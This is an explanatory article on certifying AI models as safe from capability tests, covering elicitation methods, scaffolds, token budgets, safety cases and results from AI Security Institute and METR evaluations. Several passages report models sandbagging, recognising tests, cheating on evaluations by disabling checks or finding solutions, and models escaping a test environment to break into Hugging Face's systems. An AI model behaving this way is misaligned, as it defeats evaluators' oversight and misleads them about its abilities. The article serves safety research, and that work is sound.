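# Certifying AI models as safe from capability tests, and the problem of latent skills

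## What a capability certificate claims and why a latent skill undermines it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Government institutes and independent organisations also run tests. If the tests do not show a dangerous ability, the developer may treat that as grounds for releasing the model. Such a finding is a capability certificate, which is a descriptive term rather than a legal one. It may be only a few paragraphs in the report that a company publishes with a new model.

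Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can hack a set of programs that each contain a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory. The model exploits the flaw in 5% of the programs. The developer's rules allow release if the success rate is below 20%, so the developer clears the model. A few months later, an outside researcher connects the same model to better software, and it exploits the flaw in all of the programs.

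The scores are real, but the release decision is invented. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Researchers at Google then built Project Naptime, a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo by then, so nobody cleared it for release because of the 5% score.

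The model's weights did not change between the two scores. Weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to any input. The 5% was a demonstrated capability, meaning what the model did in the tests that someone ran. The rest was a latent capability, meaning what the model had not shown but could do, starting from its present weights, with other prompts, tools or budgets, or with light training.

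A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add stronger protections or withhold the model. Testers can seldom try the dangerous act, so they use a proxy task, a safe or simpler stand-in such as finding a hidden string of text on a practice computer. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by the British government's testing body, lists the usual methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, building a scaffold, breaking through safeguards, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a capable model, such as refusals, filters and account checks. A developer can release a capable model by arguing that its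 safeguards will hold, whereas a capability certificate rests on the argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability and so has little need for safeguards.

### Who makes these findings

Developers issue most capability certificates for their own models. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in British protections.

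Outside evaluators give a second opinion, often on a schedule the developer sets. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Several governments also run bodies that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has roughly 100 staff and more money than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute neither approves nor bans models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has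 no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its early access to new American models lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a reported request from the White House.

The institute has avoided presenting its results as certificates. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. In *Early lessons* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute called an independent evaluation a "snapshot" and judged the science "too nascent" for certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

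The AI Security Institute does not seem to have revised that view. Its *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts up to 26 October 2026, includes no title or summary that announces a change. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that includes the institute, published guidance for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose, run and debug tests, but it leaves out of scope the interpretation of results, which is the step that would turn a score into a certificate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want certification in Britain for the firms that test models, not for the models themselves. The lack of an announced change is weaker evidence that the institute still holds its view than a restatement would be, since testing methods have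 changed considerably since 2024.

### The lower-bound argument

The institute's caution has a logical basis as well as a practical one. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the skill that the task requires.
2. If a model fails, the failure proves only that this test, with its particular prompts, tools and budget, did not bring the skill out.
3. Release exposes the model to more people, more methods and more time than the test did.
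4. A pass therefore bounds the model's ability from below: it can do at least what it showed.
5. Safety needs a bound from above: nobody will get the model to do more than some tolerable amount.

A pass therefore cannot establish safety by itself. Barnett and Thiergart make this argument at length, and few in the field now dispute its core. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement, concluded that current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), adds that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that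 could happen, so assessments tend to underestimate the risk.

Success on a test proves that a model has the skill only once someone has checked how it succeeded, because models sometimes score well without doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online, find solution files left in the test environment or disable the checks that would have failed them. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even a proved skill may not carry over outside the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions, one can predict its score on more questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from a standard set.

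The claim about failure is better supported. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and a model can fail a long task despite having most of the skill it requires. In a demonstration that the AI Safety Institute built with the evaluation group METR and showed in 2023, an AI agent had to steal a student volunteer's login details. In one run, it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. A pass-or-fail score would record that run as a failure without showing whether the agent was far from succeeding or lacked only one good tool. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the component skills might pick up the missing ones from material in its prompt, without further training.

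The AI Security Institute, whose staff are specialists, conceded in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated actor might after a model's release. A tester with four business days is even less likely to match what the public can draw out over months.

Showing that a model is safe against misuse requires an upper bound on what people will be able to get out of it, not on everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle establish this, provided the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous skills. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. They also help more against amateurs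 than against a hostile state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to compare with the testers'. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time would miss important threats or fail to draw out what models could do.

A model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes is harder to certify. It might use skills that no human tester has managed to bring out, in which case it is not enough for testers to be better than human attackers at bringing out the model's skills.

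### Why a skill stays latent

A test can miss a skill because the tester has not tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute warns that its lightest tier of testing, automated tests that take a few days, gives low confidence that the results show the model's most advanced abilities. Its most thorough tier can take several weeks. Testers can also focus on the wrong area. The institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one is poor evidence about another. Finally, a tester can mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. The New York Times reported that in 2026 the institute's staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. A tester who stopped after an hour of refusals would have learned very little about the model's hacking skill. More time, money and expertise can at least partly fix all of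 these problems.

A model may deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. This becomes easier with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Trying more prompts does not reliably help, because the model can do badly on each of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching, as NPR reported. The same report quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, who sees "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. If he is right, strategic sandbagging is still a risk to check for, but for now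 it is unlikely to explain any given low score.

The remaining cause is that nobody has yet invented the method that would bring the skill out. Even a tester with an unlimited budget and a fully cooperative model would face this problem. The AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation techniques as reasons to test a model again after release, even if the model has not changed. Project Naptime is hard to assign to either this cause or the tester's lack of effort, because its scaffold came after the benchmark's first results, but a determined tester might have built something like it. The difference matters to whoever signs the certificate, since a more diligent tester can correct a lack of effort but cannot use a method that is invented a year after the test.

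### Skills taught later, and the tendency to use a skill

A latent skill differs from one that somebody teaches the model afterwards. If a new scaffold raises a model's score, the existing weights already supported the ability. If a user trains the model on thousands of documents about a subject that its original training left out, the result is in effect a different model, and the old test was not wrong about the original. Fine-tuning blurs this distinction because a small amount can bring out what a model already half knows, which is why testers use it, but a large amount can add something new. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly published protein models worked as a safeguard but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A skill restored in that way looks more taught than latent. The distinction may be of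 little comfort to the public, because both kinds of skill can lead to the same harm once anyone can train the weights.

Capability also differs from propensity, the tendency to use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that refuses to write an attack program, or sandbags, may therefore still be able to write one. Another of the demonstrations from 2023 measured a model's propensity to do something it was clearly able to do. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave the model a simulated job as a stock trader and an illegal insider tip, and it traded on the tip 70% of the time. When the worry is misuse, the human user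 supplies the intention, so the model's own tendencies offer limited protection and the certificate has to address capability. Both capability and propensity matter when the worry is a model acting on its own.

### Possible skills and probable ones

The lower-bound argument shows that an undetected skill is possible, not that one is likely. Barnett and Thiergart conclude only that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the model lacks it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the skill if the model had it. A test with one prompt and one attempt would miss a great deal. But if specialists with good tools spend weeks testing a model and it still cannot write a short working program, it is very unlikely to have a latent ability to take over a defended network.

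GPT-4 Turbo's jump is also weaker support for general suspicion than it first appears. Critics picked the case because it is striking, so it does not show how often such jumps occur. Barnett and Thiergart describe significant but steady improvement on other benchmarks. The model also exploited 5% of the flaws on the first test, so it already had the skill, and the new scaffold made it more reliable. That partial success was a specific reason to expect more. Other such reasons are a better scaffold that the tester did not use, or signs that the model recognised the test. The mere possibility of a hidden skill applies equally to every tested model, so it cannot help anyone decide which models to hold back.

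## Stating the claim: from failed tests to "this model cannot"

To release a model because it failed some tests, a developer has to turn a low score into a claim about the world, such as "this model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid". Such a claim rests on an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, whoever uses it and even with its safeguards off. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers mostly relied on this argument, sometimes without stating it. They proposed writing it out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that each one covers a given use in a given operating environment.

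### Four steps from a score to a claim

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer sets out four steps. As he uses the term, a capability evaluation must set an upper bound on what the model will do once deployed.

1. Choose a risk measure. This can be a yes-or-no outcome or a quantity, such as how many hidden security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month.
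2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy result to a bound on the original risk measure.

Goemans and colleagues organise their template differently, but their main example fits these steps.

In the example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The example measures risk by level of skill rather than probability of harm, on the view that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to such a probability.

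As a proxy task, the model attempts two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in finding a hidden string. One set tests whether it can find flaws, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Testers should set the thresholds by measuring how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search to help them. A weakness of these experiments is that volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers.

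During elicitation, the model works through the challenges as an automated agent while a person adjusts its prompts and software. Testers should match their effort to the attacker they are worried about. Modest work may be enough for an amateur, but testing for misuse by a hostile state requires the best known methods. In the second case, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain.

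**Extrapolation.** If the model scores below the apprentice on both sets, the developer concludes that it cannot help the non-expert reach that level. Under the template, the developer also concludes that the model is unlikely to help with harder routes to serious harm, because this route is one of the easiest.

That last inference seems weaker than the rest. Tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for models, and a skilled attacker may get useful work out of a model when an amateur could not. Testing the model as an agent partly addresses this, because the agent does not depend on an amateur's guidance. For kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline, rather than on tests.

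### What a usable claim has to name

The same results can support a vague certificate or a precise one. Suppose that a model solves 6% of the challenges about finding flaws and 3% of those about exploiting them, and that the threshold is 20% on either set. (These figures are invented.) A vague certificate might read: "Our tests found no dangerous cyber capabilities." A precise one might read:

> Version 2.1 of the model, with its safeguards off, cannot raise a technical non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. It solved 6% of the discovery tasks and 3% of the exploitation tasks, against a threshold of 20% on either set. It had a command line, a web browser, our best scaffold and up to 5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. This finding lapses after six months, or sooner if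 we change the model or its tools.

| The claim names | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | An update under the same product name can add skills. |
| Whether safeguards were on or off | With safeguards on, a low score may reflect refusals. |
| The user it has in mind | A result for amateurs is poor evidence about a hostile state. |
| The tools and scaffold | A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, as Project Naptime did. |
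| The token budget | A model that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more. |
| The threshold | Without one set in advance, a developer can call almost any score low. |
| The period of validity | People invent new ways to draw out skills after the test. |

An outsider can refute the precise certificate by getting the same model version above 20% under the stated conditions. If the certificate is vague, the developer could answer almost any challenge by saying it meant something else by "dangerous". The precise certificate also makes clear that nobody tested for an attacker with $50,000. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria, including ones on threat relevance, elicitation and comparison baselines.

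METR published a claim of roughly this precision in November 2025, about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires and defends the resources to run independently of people. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks that take a skilled person that long about half the time. METR's pessimistic projection of OpenAI's progress over the next six months put the time horizon at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what either danger required. METR also listed what it had not assessed, including misuse and the model's alignment, and said that it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend.

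### Bounding what people extract and what the model does unprompted

METR's claim and the infrastructure example concern different dangers, and Clymer distinguishes the elicitation each requires. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what people can get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building software around it. The red team, a group that plays the attacker, has to be at least as capable as the real attackers. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent.

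"Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do if something it meets in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. There is no human attacker to compare against, so the testers have to construct a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one might, even if the real one sandbagged its tests. This is harder to justify, because the testers need to know how a model might hide a skill and whether their training would stop it from doing so.

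The Hugging Face incident of 2026 shows why the second bound matters. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's report that models taking a cyber test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's solutions. The test had prompted the models to hack, but they chose this target themselves. A certificate limited to what a malicious user could extract would not have covered that choice.

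Both bounds are easier to establish for a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. But scaffolds and training methods improve, and Clymer doubts that any developer can build a red team to match "the entirety of the ML research community". He proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as conditions change, so that the red team can use the same newly published methods as the attackers. This works only if the developer keeps control of the weights. After publishing them, the developer can still discover that the model has become dangerous but can no longer withdraw every copy.

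### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind a claim of this kind, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. For an existing model, they list three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task either.
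- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

For misuse, they think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm without needing the proxy skill. They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. They want regulators to be able to halt development, not just reject the certificate, if a developer cannot justify its assumptions.

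That rule is severe, because Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. A developer could reasonably object that it would stop work on models that pose little danger. The demand for disclosure is easier to accept, because disclosure is useful even when the justification is incomplete. For example, Goemans and colleagues claim that sandbagging and weak effort by testers are the only key sources of under-elicitation, but they mark this claim as an unsupported assumption, so readers of their template at least know to question it.

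METR has tried something similar in practice. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for the evaluation of GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published its main assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified these statements, so much of the justification for its assumptions was OpenAI's word. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report.

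Doubts about individual assumptions also add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of the cyber template with seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, the overall confidence would be only about 48%. Several independent arguments for the same claim could raise the overall confidence, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues caution that it is difficult to put credible numbers on confidence.

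### Proxy tasks err in both directions

Of Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions, the validity of the proxy is the easiest for evaluators to check by experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. This gap can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that a benchmark can overestimate how often a model's code is good enough to use. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests grade the result. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written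 changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better elicitation could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

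Smaller errors also occurred in the other direction. METR checked failed changes for 27 software problems and found one where the automated tests had rejected a valid fix. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

For a capability certificate, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can clear a model that should have been held back, while an overestimate mostly causes false alarms. METR uses this asymmetry when it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability, since agents have rarely done as well in real settings as on benchmarks. That reasoning may not fully carry over to hacking, because a maintainer may reject working code for being untidy, but an attacker only needs it to work.

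### Failure by a wide margin

The inability argument is strongest when a model fails even the easy parts of a dangerous task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing a model on component skills and simplified versions of the task. Suppose a model cannot find a flaw when told which file contains it, and cannot exploit a flaw when given a full description. It would need both skills, and many others, to attack a defended network on its own. A better scaffold might supply one missing skill, but it is much less likely to supply all of them.

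A wide margin also makes the other assumptions less critical, since the conclusion can hold even if the proxy is inexact and the red team misses some methods. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can reason similarly about models well behind the leading ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, describes clearing a new model because it is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. Any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new model.

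Clymer and colleagues nevertheless rate the argument's "scalability" as weak, because they expect any AI able to automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous skills too. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" (Transformer, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). One sign came from a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts.

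For the most capable models, the prediction was largely right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites 2025 reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of developers warning that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. A developer that cannot rule out a harmful capability cannot make an inability argument, even if nobody has shown that the model can do the harm.

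In cyber security, the stronger evidence came in 2026. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that trend, and that a new version of Mythos completed every attack simulation the institute had. By July, several companies were building harder and more realistic tests, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

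Inability arguments about loss of control lasted somewhat longer, and METR was still making one in November 2025. In its later proposal, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks, among other things, whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Lawrence Chan of METR had already said in the Transformer article that he expected "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to give way to a claim that it cannot do them while people are watching closely.

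## Testing with enough time, tools and attempts

To elicit a model's skills, testers often change what it reads, which tools it has and how long it can keep trying, without altering its weights. Users can often make the same changes after release for a few dollars, so a certificate based on tests without them would soon be out of date. Fine-tuning, which alters the weights, can bring out skills that these methods miss.

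### How an unchanged model scores higher

A tester can include a few solved examples in the prompt, or tell the model to split a problem into parts and reason through them before answering. A model writes one token at a time and reads back what it has already written, so it can build on written intermediate steps. Tools let the model check its work. With a command line, a model that writes an attack program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault, instead of having to guess whether the program runs.

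A scaffold repeats this cycle and manages the model's memory. A long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record and continues from the summary. A larger token budget then lets the attempt run longer, so the model can explore more routes and recover from more mistakes.

Repeated attempts help when success is partly a matter of luck. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one worked. In hacking that is usually easy, since the attacker can see whether an attempt obtained the password.

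The quality of elicitation work varies from one tester to the next. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to make its staff more consistent. Staff establish a baseline score, plan their analysis and run a pilot study. They also look for egregious failures they can fix, such as a model using a tool wrongly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report both the methods that worked and those that did not, so that colleagues don't repeat the unsuccessful ones.

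### An early estimate of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale by asking by what factor a developer would have had to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. If a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would have taken five times as much computing power in training, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

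Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Only some of these involved fine-tuning. Adding solved examples to the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, but less on other tests. Asking the model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. An agent scaffold called LATS gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost.

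Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on scores in other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. A gain of 10 on one benchmark does not make a model as good overall as one trained with ten times the compute, because many of the methods help only with particular tasks. The figures are also old. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so a prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking probably adds less than it did in 2023. The estimate is still good evidence that the test method can matter as much as a large difference between models, but multiplying a 2026 score by it would be a mistake.

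### What larger budgets revealed in 2026

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep token budgets small. Many models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that recent models, by contrast, made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one round of the model acting and reading the result. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, recent models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

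Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If a developer had set its threshold at 50% and the trend continued, the model would reach it after another 3.7 doublings, at about 650 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost the institute around $10. Even at 13 times that price, an attempt would cost well under the $1,000 available to the amateur attacker in the cyber safety case template. The trend might well stop before 650 million tokens, but a test that ended at 50 million could not show that it would.

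*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work beyond hacking. The researchers, all at the institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and reused earlier data from two cyber tests. They used one simple scaffold throughout and gave each model five independent attempts at each task, with up to 999 answers allowed per attempt. In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

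The researchers then compared the score at their own ceiling with the score at the budget that published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, at most | Study's ceiling | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
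| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied greatly between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. On the two software benchmarks, models given the largest published budgets already performed nearly as well as they could with this scaffold.

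AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a larger gain for software, with performance improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It gives about 22% for mathematical and academic tasks. The two software figures are compatible because they start from different token budgets. Software tests miss a lot at 1 million tokens but very little at the budgets of the most generous published tests. Readers often cannot tell which kind of test they are looking at, because 42 of the 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget.

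### Longer tasks need more tokens

For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the institute compared the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The tokens needed grow as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

As a rough guide, the institute says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. These steps are steeper than the fitted power law allows, since under that law an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. It seems safest to treat the figures as orders of magnitude. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, which cannot include tasks that no agent has solved.

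Even so, the relationship implies that any test with a fixed budget is biased, because the budget cuts off the longest tasks first and a serious attack is likely to be a long task. The institute estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

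The institute keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because it makes old and new models comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. These are good reasons to use a low budget for measuring progress, but not for certifying that a skill is absent. The institute's estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with this limit. When the institute later looked at models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

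### The Last Ones

The clearest example of a hidden skill comes from a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. In the institute's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a fictional company's network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, it must explore the network, steal login details, move from one machine to another and take apart unfamiliar software to learn how it works. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The institute first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it, and later raised this to about 20.

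AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In a 32-step scenario with a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Across this scenario and a smaller one that simulates an industrial control system, raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the test needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

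Later models finished the attack when given up to 100 million tokens. The institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped at 10 million and recorded only whether the model got the data, every model would have scored zero. Claude Mythos Preview would have looked no more able to complete the attack than GPT-4o, and a developer could have certified both on the same evidence.

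Counting steps would have shown the difference between them. It also shows that a curve can flatten for more than one reason. McFadyen and colleagues examined the curves of five models on this range, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off with most of the attack complete.

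The Last Ones is a small network with no active defences, so finishing it does not prove that a model could break into a well-run company. In December 2026 the institute reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has hardened systems and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, which was generous in March, would have cut off at least half of those runs. This test also has weaknesses, because nobody was watching the network for intruders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. But the institute warned that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

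### When the scaffold hides the skill

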